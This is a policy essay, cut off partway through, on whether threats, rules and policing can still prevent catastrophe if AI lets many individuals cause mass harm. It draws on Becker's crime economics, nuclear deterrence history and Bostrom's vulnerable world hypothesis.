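# Can threats and rules prevent catastrophe when AI lets many individuals cause it?

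## What external coercion is and when it counts as reliable

Governments limit serious violence mostly through external coercion. They threaten killers with prison, enforce rules about who may keep explosives or work with dangerous germs, and send police to stop attacks already under way. These methods developed when a person acting alone could usually kill a handful of people and, very rarely, hundreds. Some writers on AI and biotechnology doubt that the methods would still work if many private individuals could each cause mass death, using AI for expertise they once lacked. Others think threats, rules and policing will remain considerably more effective than the doubters expect.

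Murder laws and long prison sentences restrain most of the people who would otherwise kill someone, and they have never needed to restrain all of them. The dispute is over whether they would restrain every one of those people if each could kill a million.

### Threats, force and conscience

External coercion here means restraint from outside the person, whether by a threatened punishment, an enforced rule, or physical force that stops the act. Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* distinguishes physical from volitional coercion. Physical coercion works on the body, as when guards lock a man in a cell. Volitional coercion works on choice, as when a victim hands a robber his wallet so as not to die. Robert Nozick's 1969 article, which set the terms of the modern debate, dealt only with threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia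 of Philosophy's *Coercion*, earlier writers had counted force as well. One of them, J. R. Lucas, took imprisonment as the model case because a cell thwarts a stubborn man whether or not anyone regards it as a penalty. The older, wider sense is the useful one for mass harm, because a state that cannot frighten an attacker may still be able to seize him.

(Kiener adds that most theorists use "coerce" only where the coercion works. Others use it for the technique, successful or not. The second usage fits better here, because whether the technique succeeds is exactly what people disagree about.)

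A bank robbery illustrates the main forms of external coercion. In deterrence by punishment, a would-be robber stays home because he fears a ten-year sentence. In deterrence by denial, he stays home because he expects the vault to keep him from getting any money. A good defence also stops people it did not deter, since a robber who has never heard of the vault still can't get into it. In interception, a patrol car stops him on the way, whatever he wants or fears. The definitions of the two kinds of deterrence follow Mazarr (2021), *Understanding Deterrence*, a survey in which a RAND Corporation analyst writes mostly about states.

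Mazarr reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. An invader can see the troops in his path, but he has to guess whether the defender will carry out a threat to punish him and accept the risks of doing so. That ranking assumes the defence is effective. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection of essays on keeping states away from biological weapons, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that defences against these weapons are generally weak, so a policy based mainly on denial could attract states and terror groups to them.

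Internal restraint means refraining from harm because of one's own values, habits or sympathies. Most people have never looked up the penalty for murder, and presumably would not start killing if parliament abolished it. Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, distinguished between duty, which is the ethical incentive to obey the law, and the other incentives the law needs for people whom duty does not move, such as their aversion to punishment. Internal restraint and external coercion are not always easy to separate. Aquinas thought that "force and fear" could in time habituate bad men into virtue. If so, some internal restraint began as a response to threats. John Stuart Mill worried about social stigma, which comes from other people although no official enforces it. Mere disapproval of that kind falls outside external coercion as defined above.

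Conscience and policing together keep the murder rate low, and we can't tell from the rate alone how much each contributes. Anyone who gives the law all the credit will expect too much of it when dealing with people whom conscience doesn't restrain.

### Hobbes on the equal power to kill

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that ordinary people's power to kill one another is a reason to have a state. He starts from the observation that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by secret plotting or by joining with others. Because people are roughly equal in ability, they have equal hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies, and since each can see this coming, it makes sense for each to strike first. Without "a common power to keep them all in awe", people therefore live in a war of everyone against everyone,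 which for Hobbes includes a standing readiness to fight as well as actual fighting.

So Hobbes argues for coercion because the power to kill is widely shared. Modern doubters start from much the same premise but conclude that, past a certain level of shared power, the state's coercion is no longer enough. Two of Hobbes's assumptions keep him from that conclusion. He assumes that killers kill only a few people at a time, so the sovereign survives to punish them. He also assumes that they want to live, and he lists fear of death first among the passions that incline men to peace.

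Even so, Hobbes did not think that law alone was enough to keep people safe. He observed that his reader travels armed and locks his doors at night, even though he knows that laws and armed officers exist to punish anyone who harms him. These precautions are a form of denial, which makes a crime harder to commit, and people add them because they don't fully trust punishment to protect them.

### When a threat should work

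The standard formal account of punishment comes from an economist. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as a choice like any other: a person commits an offence if he expects more utility (satisfaction, roughly) from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. The expected utility of the offence is

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U turns money into utility. Y is what the offender gains, "monetary plus psychic", so revenge and glory count along with cash. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the whole expression comes down to Y − pf. If his next best option is worth nothing to him, he abstains when

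Y < p · f

or in words, when the gain is smaller than the chance of punishment times its severity. Say a fraud would bring in $10,000, and the punishment would be as bad for the fraudster as losing $60,000. With a one in four chance of conviction the expected cost is $15,000, and he leaves it alone. At one in ten the expected cost is $6,000 and he goes ahead.

The inequality looks undemanding. But quite a lot has to hold before a threat of punishment can do any work on a person:

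1. Somebody must be able to identify him. As Lawrence Freedman's introduction to the same volume as Mazarr's survey points out, denial can work against an unknown attacker, while punishment runs into trouble unless the defender can name the guilty party accurately. This is hard even with whole countries. A study that the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection cites counted 44 countries under suspicion of pursuing biological weapons at some time since 1915, and judged that 18 of them had probably never had a programme.
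2. He must survive the act, or else care about something that the state can still harm.
3. He must know of the threat. Nozick made this part of what coercion is: the coercer has to communicate a claim to the person.
4. He must believe it, which for Mazarr means believing in both the capability and the will behind it.
5. He must weigh it against what he wants. Becker says that his approach does not require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, so a rough sense of the odds will do, but a person who weighs nothing is out of its reach.

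A professional burglar meets all five conditions. The formula cannot tell us whether people who would want to cause mass death also meet them; that takes evidence. Denial requires less, since the defender need not know who the attacker is. Interception does not depend on the attacker's beliefs, but someone has to find him in time.

The punishment f also has a ceiling. Becker remarks that if deterrence were the only aim, authorities could raise the probability of conviction close to 1, set the punishment above the gain, and so reduce offences "almost at will". That is plausible for theft, but a state that already imprisons a man for life for killing one person can add very little punishment for killing more, even a million. Y has no such ceiling, because someone who wants mass death for its own sake may value it above anything a court could take from him. Y then exceeds f, and even certain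 punishment (p = 1) fails to deter him. Such people belong to the undeterrable minority central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument.

### What "reliable" has to mean

Criminal law fails every day and is still very much worth having. Becker was blunt about this. His paper asks "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished", and answers by minimising a total loss:

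L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b · p · f · O

Here O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, and C the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the loss from the punishments themselves, with b adjusting it to cover everyone and not just the offender. Since police cost money and prison hurts people, the best policy stops well short of preventing every offence. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, calls the result an optimal amount of crime. In the American figures that Becker used, crime and the fight against it cost about $21 billion in 1965, almost 4 per cent of national income, and the authorities spent around $500 on the average reported major felony. He thought the damage might well be larger than the official estimates, but a country can sustain a loss of that size for a very long time.

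How reliable coercion must be depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people in a country would each kill one person this year if nothing external prevented them, and that the law stops 99% of them. The remaining 100 kill 100 people, which is terrible but something large countries live with. If each of the 10,000 instead had the means and the wish to kill a million people, the same success rate would leave 100 million dead. Even a 99.99% success rate would leave one failure and a million dead.

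The starting number should probably be far below 10,000, because most murderers want to kill a particular person, not a million people. Most of the dispute depends on how many people the number should include and how many of them would have the means.

Coercion counts as reliable when its failures are few and small enough for a society to bear and recover from. Reliability therefore depends on the harm as well as the method. The same police force can be reliable against burglary but unreliable against mass killing, even if it does its job equally well in both cases. The standard doesn't require zero failures, which no safety measure can achieve.

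This is all compatible with Becker's model, in which the optimal probability of conviction (p) and severity of punishment (f) both rise as offences do more damage. In the American data he examined, the more serious felonies did carry higher odds of conviction and longer terms. Applied to catastrophe, the model implies enormous spending on catching people. But ordinary enforcement relies heavily on second chances. Police who miss a burglar the first time may catch him after his fourth house, and then, as Becker notes, he cannot offend while he is in prison. When a single act is enough to cause a catastrophe, police who fail to stop it have no later chance to prevent the harm. The threat of punishment also assumes that courts will still function afterwards.

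### Whom a rule binds, and for how long

External coercion includes rules that target the person who might cause harm, such as a murder statute, and rules that target whoever sells the means, such as a licensing rule for explosives shops. Arguments that threats cannot work often concern only the first kind of rule.

Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, divide the problem of biological weapons along similar lines. They would try to influence states' intentions by making programmes more visible, tracing attacks to their authors and holding violators to account. For groups and individuals outside government, they think the most effective strategy is to limit capabilities, because such people do not typically share states' economic and political goals and may have an apocalyptic vision. In practice, limiting one person's capabilities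 tends to mean coercing somebody else, such as a supplier. A supplier has a business, an address and a licence to lose, so he meets all five conditions for a working threat even when his customer meets none. A company that sells access to an AI model able to give dangerous help would also be a supplier in this sense.

This approach works only while the attacker needs something that a supplier can refuse him. In the collection's introduction, Yassif and the editor, Nathan Paxton, doubt that controls on materials or knowledge would stop states, which have money and can find civilian uses for much of the same science.

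How long private attackers will keep needing suppliers is a question about what this report calls a control window, the months or years during which few enough actors hold a dangerous capability for governments to control it. The term is not an established one. A control window closes as equipment gets cheaper and methods spread. It differs from a decision window, which is the minutes or hours in a crisis during which someone can still check an alarm and stop a launch. Every alarm opens a new decision window, and better sensors or a calmer officer can lengthen it, but more time to check an alarm does not keep a control window open.

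## How nuclear deterrence works among a few states, and its windows of control

Nuclear weapons gave a few governments the power to kill millions of people within hours, and none of those governments has used one in war since August 1945. No other episode offers as much evidence that threats can restrain people able to cause a catastrophe. But the conditions were unusual, because the weapons have had few owners, all of them states with cities that an enemy could easily locate. How much we can infer about private attackers depends on which of these conditions deterrence required.

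### What a threat of retaliation needs

Much of the theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguishes physical force from threats in war, calling the first "brute force" and the second "the power to hurt". Before 1945, an army usually had to win before it could do decisive harm to the enemy's population. With nuclear weapons, either side can destroy the other's cities without defeating its army, so winning on the battlefield no longer protects a country's population.

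Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, connected this kind of threat with the older practice of defending territory. Snyder's attacker considers how much he values his objective, how much each possible response would harm him, how likely each response is, and whether he could still achieve the objective in spite of it. Becker's would-be offender makes much the same calculation, but faces prison instead of retaliation.

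The threat counts in that calculation only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return, which strategists call a secure second strike. Schelling illustrates the danger of lacking one with two gunfighters in a Western town, each certainly able to kill the other. Only the slower one dies, so both have a reason to draw first. In the 1950s, supporters of "minimum deterrence" thought a few hundred bombs would be enough, because an enemy can be destroyed only once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) contrasts this view with an essay by Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, who argued that a country may not be able to deliver the bombs it owned before an attack. The force has to survive the attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite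 any shelters. The government must also be able to afford the force year after year and run it safely in peacetime. Missile submarines later solved much of the problem for the richer nuclear states. Even so, a force that can survive an attack by one known rival may not survive attacks by several, and planners can't decide how large it should be without some idea of whom they might face.

The enemy also has to believe that the country would retaliate. This is hard to achieve, because a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying someone else's. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American troops would defend France. Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. A country can make its threat more believable by giving up the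 option of backing down, as a general does when he burns the bridge behind his own army. It can also let the risk of war rise to a point where nobody fully controls it.

The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes its "Dead Hand" system, which, once switched on, looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and then checked whether the leadership could still communicate. If not, the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz also ran experiments in which British members of parliament and members of the public considered an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, with differently worded Russian threats. Participants found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. Automating the threats added some credibility, but not consistently across the studies. All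 these remedies assume a known opponent who is paying attention. The superpowers spent decades studying each other's budgets, speeches and troop movements, and no government could study thousands of unknown individuals that closely.

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would retaliate against the Soviet Union. He could assign blame in advance because only the Soviet Union could have put such missiles there. Satellites and radar can also trace a ballistic missile back to its launch site. If a bomb arrived some other way, investigators would at least start with a short list of possible owners.

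Finally, the person at that address must have a country to lose, know of the threat, and have enough self-control to weigh it before acting. Schelling adds that the threat must come with an assurance, usually unspoken, that he will escape the harm if he complies. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to hold back. The two sides' interests also must not be completely opposed, since we have no bargain to offer an enemy who wants only our suffering. Heads of government have mostly met these conditions, and there have been few enough of these leaders for intelligence services to study each one closely.

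Schelling's example of a man who does not meet them comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. The London police know that a chemist supplies anarchists with explosives, but they leave him alone because he carries a flask of explosive in his jacket with his hand on the detonator, and they believe he would set it off. Schelling uses the story to show that a reputation for fanaticism can help a state in bargaining with other states. The chemist is also a private individual who deters the state, with a device that would kill only the people near him.

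The number of relationships to manage also grows faster than the number of actors. Two rivals have one relationship. Nine states form 36 pairs, most of them not hostile, and diplomats can more or less keep track of those. A thousand independent actors would form 499,500 pairs.

### Controlling the people near the weapons

The threat of retaliation is aimed at governments, but many thousands of other people, including missile crews, pilots, guards and technicians, have worked within reach of a nuclear weapon. Some of them must at times have been drunk, suicidal or furious with their superiors. No government has relied on fear of enemy retaliation to restrain them.

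Governments limit what one person acting alone can do with nuclear weapons. American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. The armed services screen people before letting them near weapons and remove those who become unreliable. Permissive action links, which are coded locks on the weapons, stop a thief or a rogue officer from setting one off without the code. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recount in *AI and the A-bomb* that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union. Each side had an interest in the other's weapons being locked, since a stolen Soviet bomb, for example, could have killed Americans.

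These measures are denial and interception, and the armed forces can apply them because they own the weapons and buildings and employ the people who work there. The measures leave gaps at the top of the chain of command. An American president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to others in various circumstances, which makes retaliation more certain but gives more people the power to start a war. Still, threats alone had to restrain very few people, so eighty years of nuclear peace do not prove that threats can restrain everybody with access to a terrible weapon.

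Outsiders face a different obstacle, which is getting the fissile material for a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that knowledge of how to build the bomb did not stay secret for long. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium, however, remained scarce. Inspectors can watch the specialised plants that make them, so the plants are a chokepoint. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment removes this obstacle. A private group with a good design but no fissile material cannot build a bomb, so nobody has had to find out whether a threat would deter it.

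### Minutes in which to check an alarm

Schelling thought the main thing new about nuclear weapons was their speed. He wrote that the United States could have exterminated a defenceless Japan with older weapons, but only through a long campaign that would have given people time to lose the will to continue. A nuclear war might be over before the leaders waging it had slept.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in perhaps ten or fifteen minutes. Officers need part of that time to detect and assess the launch, so the leader's window to decide may be under ten minutes. Some governments have planned to launch on warning, which means firing their silo-based missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. The window is shorter when a state's weapons are more vulnerable, so a state with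 missiles safely at sea has less reason to hurry.

Two false alarms show what can happen inside the window. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, but he could not have known at the time that the sensors had reacted to sunlight glinting off high clouds. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice, but it had not reached the Russian radar crews, who saw something resembling a missile from a submarine. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already active when officers concluded, within minutes, that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

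The safeguards worked both times, in that someone had the chance to doubt the alarm and did, but in 1983 much depended on one officer's temperament. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cautions that the famous cases may be a fraction of the total, because governments may have kept others secret. She expects artificial intelligence in warning and command systems to leave even less time for judgement, though she also reports the hope that better analysis would reduce misreadings.

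A decision window exists only where an organisation requires several people to handle an alarm before a weapon can be used. A private attacker who has already decided to act has no such window, because no duty officer can overrule him.

### Years in which to limit the owners

The control window for nuclear weapons opened in 1945, when only the United States had them. American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. According to the Asterisk essay, a 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report.

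Before that, the United States had proposed giving up national control. Its Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Four decades later, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko wrote that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, regardless of the plan.

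By the early 1960s most forecasters expected the window of control to close. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make the bomb had so far made it. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s. The predicted spread did not happen, and Robichaud counted nine nuclear-armed countries in 2023. South Africa had built six warheads and then dismantled them.

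The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gets much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, perhaps more than it deserves. States that had already tested weapons promised not to share the technology, and the other signatories promised not to acquire weapons and to accept inspection of their civilian plants. But France and China declined to join at first, as did India, Israel, Pakistan and others with active programmes. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. India's 1974 test alarmed the major powers, which then built stronger controls. Exporters agreed to sell certain listed items only under inspection, and the superpowers pressed their allies to forgo weapons while offering them protection. Countries that cheated risked sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

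Even then, Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably succeed. He thinks there are few nuclear states mainly because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. This is evidence against the assumption that dangerous technology always spreads, but it also limits what the case can show about private attackers. A government that gives up the bomb can get an ally's protection, trade and a better reputation in exchange. Someone who wants to kill a great many people has no use for a security guarantee. The scarcity of fissile material was the main obstacle for people like that.

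### Estimating the yearly risk

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said that nuclear war within a decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically. Schelling (2005) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to find this exaggerated. Later analysts have tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, published an estimate in 2008 for a single route to war, a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplied four numbers:

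yearly risk = rate of triggering events × chance of a major crisis × chance of nuclear use × chance of all-out war

He counted three triggering events in fifty years, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three became a major crisis, so he set the second factor at one third. He had no data for the last two factors, so he used a range of 10 to 50 per cent for each. Multiplying the four factors gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, or between one chance in 5,000 and one in 200. Other routes to war would add to this risk.

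Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled a different route to nuclear war in 2013, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire in response. They combined public information on past alarms and crises with assumed probabilities that leaders would believe a false alarm. Their central estimate of the chance of such a war was around 1 per cent a year, with a range from hundredths of a per cent to several per cent. The estimate depended heavily on whether they assumed the mistake could happen in calm times or only during a crisis.

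Neither estimate is a measurement. The numbers that matter most, such as how often a leader would believe a false alarm, are the ones nobody has observed. But the estimates do show how little a quiet history can settle. If the risk is a constant p each year, the chance of getting through n years without a war is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years is 45 per cent. At Hellman's upper figure, the chance is 67 per cent. Our record is therefore unsurprising under either assumption, but a risk of 1 per cent a year, if it continued, would still make war more likely than not over the next eighty years. The record is evidence against much higher figures. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for eighty years would be less than 2 per cent.

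That last inference needs some caution, because only survivors can review the record. But most wars involving nuclear weapons would leave plenty of people to write about them, and a few bombs on a battlefield certainly would. The absence of small nuclear attacks is therefore real evidence, unlike the absence of human extinction, which any historian would observe however dangerous the past had been.

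### Stability or luck

Kenneth Waltz, the leading optimist among theorists of international relations, thought the record showed stability. He argued that nuclear weapons make the harm of war so easy to calculate that even mediocre leaders judge it correctly. Zatsepina quotes his conclusion that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states "approaches zero". He even thought the world could become safer if more states acquired nuclear weapons.

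Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that nuclear weapons are in the hands of organisations with their own routines, rivalries and reasons to hide mistakes. For his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* he went through American military records and found dangerous incidents that earlier accounts had missed. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was an intruder, and raised the alarm. This set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

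Waltz could answer that nothing exploded and that the scares made governments more careful, and Sagan could reply that an organisation learns little from near misses it hides. The incidents count against Waltz's "approaches zero" claim, I think decisively, if he meant it to cover accidents as well as deliberate attacks. But we can't tell from them how close any came to war.

A third explanation, besides fear and luck, is a taboo. Schelling gives much of the credit to this shared sense that nuclear weapons of any size are different in kind from other weapons. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted it removed. By 1964 President Johnson was speaking of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used nuclear weapons against another. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, and Britain did not use them in the Falklands. The Soviet Union did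 not use them in Afghanistan, though it was losing to opponents who had none, and Schelling doubts that it even considered doing so.

Fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy cannot explain those cases, though fear of how other powers would react may partly explain them. To the extent that leaders held back out of their own revulsion, the nuclear record overstates what threats achieved. As with the murder rate, the overall record does not show how much of the restraint came from each cause. A person who wants mass death presumably does not share the taboo against using such weapons.

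### What carries over to AI

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue first that the technologies differ. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls AI a general-purpose technology whose strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, which gives inspectors a threshold to monitor. No such threshold separates an AI model that helps chemists find drugs from one that helps a terrorist make a poison. AI developers are also mostly private. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. Inspectors can notice a shipment of reactor fuel or centrifuges, but a model file can cross borders unseen, and anyone who has it can copy it.

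The critics disagree about computer chips. Klyman and Piliero think advanced chips are a finite physical input, as fissile material is, and that governments can control them. AI Frontiers carries the opposite view, citing large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and efficiency improvements that let developers do more with fewer chips. Both may be right over different periods, since chip controls could hold back the builders of the largest models for some years without holding back people who run a smaller model released by someone else.

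Hatz accepts most of these differences but still finds the comparison useful. She finds that researchers use it in three ways that don't require nuclear weapons and AI to be closely alike. They borrow concepts from it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to rivalry between AI powers. They draw warnings from it, including the Baruch Plan's warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. They also use it to make radical ideas discussable, because serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy. On this view, it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

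This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support the stronger claim that threats would restrain many private attackers because they restrained a few governments. None of the three uses requires that claim, and most of the works in the review compare AI itself with the bomb, whereas the concern here is that AI could help people cause a catastrophe by some other means. For that problem, the nuclear order's layers of custody and control over scarce inputs are a more promising model. Hatz reports a difficulty that Sastry and colleagues also raise in their work on controlling computing power, which is that trained model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI system, have no direct nuclear parallel. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a government cannot recall them, whereas it can keep inspecting an enrichment plant.

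## The argument that coercion fails when many people can cause a catastrophe

The scarcity of fissile material has kept private groups from building nuclear weapons, but that scarcity is an accident of physics. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had been different, and concludes that threats of punishment would not have been enough to prevent catastrophe. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *vulnerable world hypothesis* cites Bertrand Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords as arguably an early version of the idea, although Russell was talking about nuclear war.

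### "Easy nukes"

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Turning the idea into a weapon took kilograms of material that only a large industry could produce. In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard instead realises that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt, and the government shuts every university physics department. The dismissed physicists try to guess the reason, and some guess right. One tells a friend to impress him. Another publishes because he thinks the ban is useless. Scientists abroad work it out for themselves. Even if nearly everyone is discreet, each person who learns the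 secret makes a leak more likely, and with enough people a leak becomes almost certain.

The government then tries to restrict the materials. It can't get rid of metal, and although it could ban glass and seize batteries, people would hide some of them, and broken glass would lie around for a long time. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people with political grudges and a few who are curious about what would happen would destroy many cities. The survivors abandon the remaining cities and live without electricity, under constant police raids, with execution on the spot for owning banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, governments collapse and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

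The state in this story fails even though execution on the spot is about as severe as punishment gets. It fails because it has to frighten everyone, and a few people are not afraid of punishment.

As far as anyone knows, no such bomb exists, but the story makes it harder to believe that mass destruction has to be expensive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000. The cost of energy therefore doesn't keep nuclear weapons out of private hands, and people had no reason in 1933 to expect that the material would.

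### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we have no way of putting a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological development, if it continues, will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

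1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts virtually impossible for individuals and small groups. This holds even for acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose, which would include any transgressive act of mass harm.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake.
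3. People's motives are diverse. Many actors, both individuals and states, pursue money, power or comfort, and some would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom calls the world "semi-anarchic" because states enforce laws but their control is incomplete. Even well-run states have not eliminated murder, and he thinks the same small gap in control would matter far more if each person they failed to stop could do far more damage.

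By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the bar well below human extinction because he wanted to include events bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

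Bostrom's threshold for calling a world vulnerable is still very high. An attack that killed ten million people would fall far below it, even though that attack would be the worst crime any private person had ever committed. Coercion could therefore become unreliable in a world that does not meet his threshold.

He treats the hypothesis as an open question and says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

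### Why certain capture would not be enough

Whether a technology creates an "easy nukes" vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines a version in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a germ able to kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

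In the "easy nukes" scenario itself, a single bomber destroys one city, and civilisation survives. The danger comes from many bombers, who need not know one another or agree on anything. A few hundred people acting separately would destroy a few hundred cities. Bostrom thinks the existence of such people "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, given a small chance that any randomly chosen person would want to do such a thing. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion.

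This is why Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". He has in mind offenders whose gain, in Becker's model, exceeds any punishment a court could impose. "Caught" here has to mean caught after the act, because catching offenders beforehand would be interception, which he believes could work if states watched people closely enough. He is therefore more doubtful of threats, and of the amount of policing that states do now, than of external coercion as such.

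The law of large numbers supports this argument less than it seems to. It lets us estimate the number of undeterrable people from their share of the population, but that share has to be established separately. If it were one in a billion, the world would contain about eight such people, too few to devastate civilisation if the technology required hundreds of bombers.

Bostrom's list of motives also includes both people whom threats could deter and people whom they could not. An extortionist wants to survive and get rich, so certain capture ought to deter him. It would presumably deter many of the merely curious too. Someone who is delusional, or who hates a city's inhabitants more than he values his own life, might go ahead anyway. The group of people who would destroy a city if they could get away with it is therefore larger, perhaps much larger, than the minority who can't be deterred.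 Bostrom's conclusion requires only that minority, but the difference in size between the two groups is the number of people threats could stop.

### How "safe first strike" differs

Bostrom compares "easy nukes" with a case in which only large states have nuclear weapons, but missile submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a wide area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could count on being able to strike back. Whichever attacked first would survive relatively unscathed, or might believe it would, and the other would be destroyed. Like Schelling's gunfighters, each would have a reason to attack first for fear that the other would.

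In "safe first strike", the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors, whose motives can be ordinary. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear attack would choose to, a handful of nuclear states would be little cause for alarm. In "easy nukes", almost nobody wants to cause a catastrophe, but so many people can that a few of them are bound to want to.

States and individuals therefore require different remedies. In "safe first strike", restoring a secure second strike would remove most of the temptation to attack, and so would better relations. Bostrom remarks that the situation would be much less alarming between countries on terms like those of Finland and Sweden. Governments respond to such changes because they want to survive. A stronger threat doesn't deter a bomber who doesn't care whether he survives, and diplomacy between governments doesn't reach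 him.

Coercion does not fail just because there are many offenders, though. In another of Bostrom's cases, a worse version of global warming, millions of people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. States can punish polluters after the fact, and it does not matter if a few escape, because the harm builds up slowly. Threats are likely to fail when there are many possible offenders and a single offence would do enormous harm.

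### A formula for survival

John Sotos, a physician, put this combination into a formula while studying why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) proposes that technical civilisations may tend to destroy themselves once many of their members have the means.

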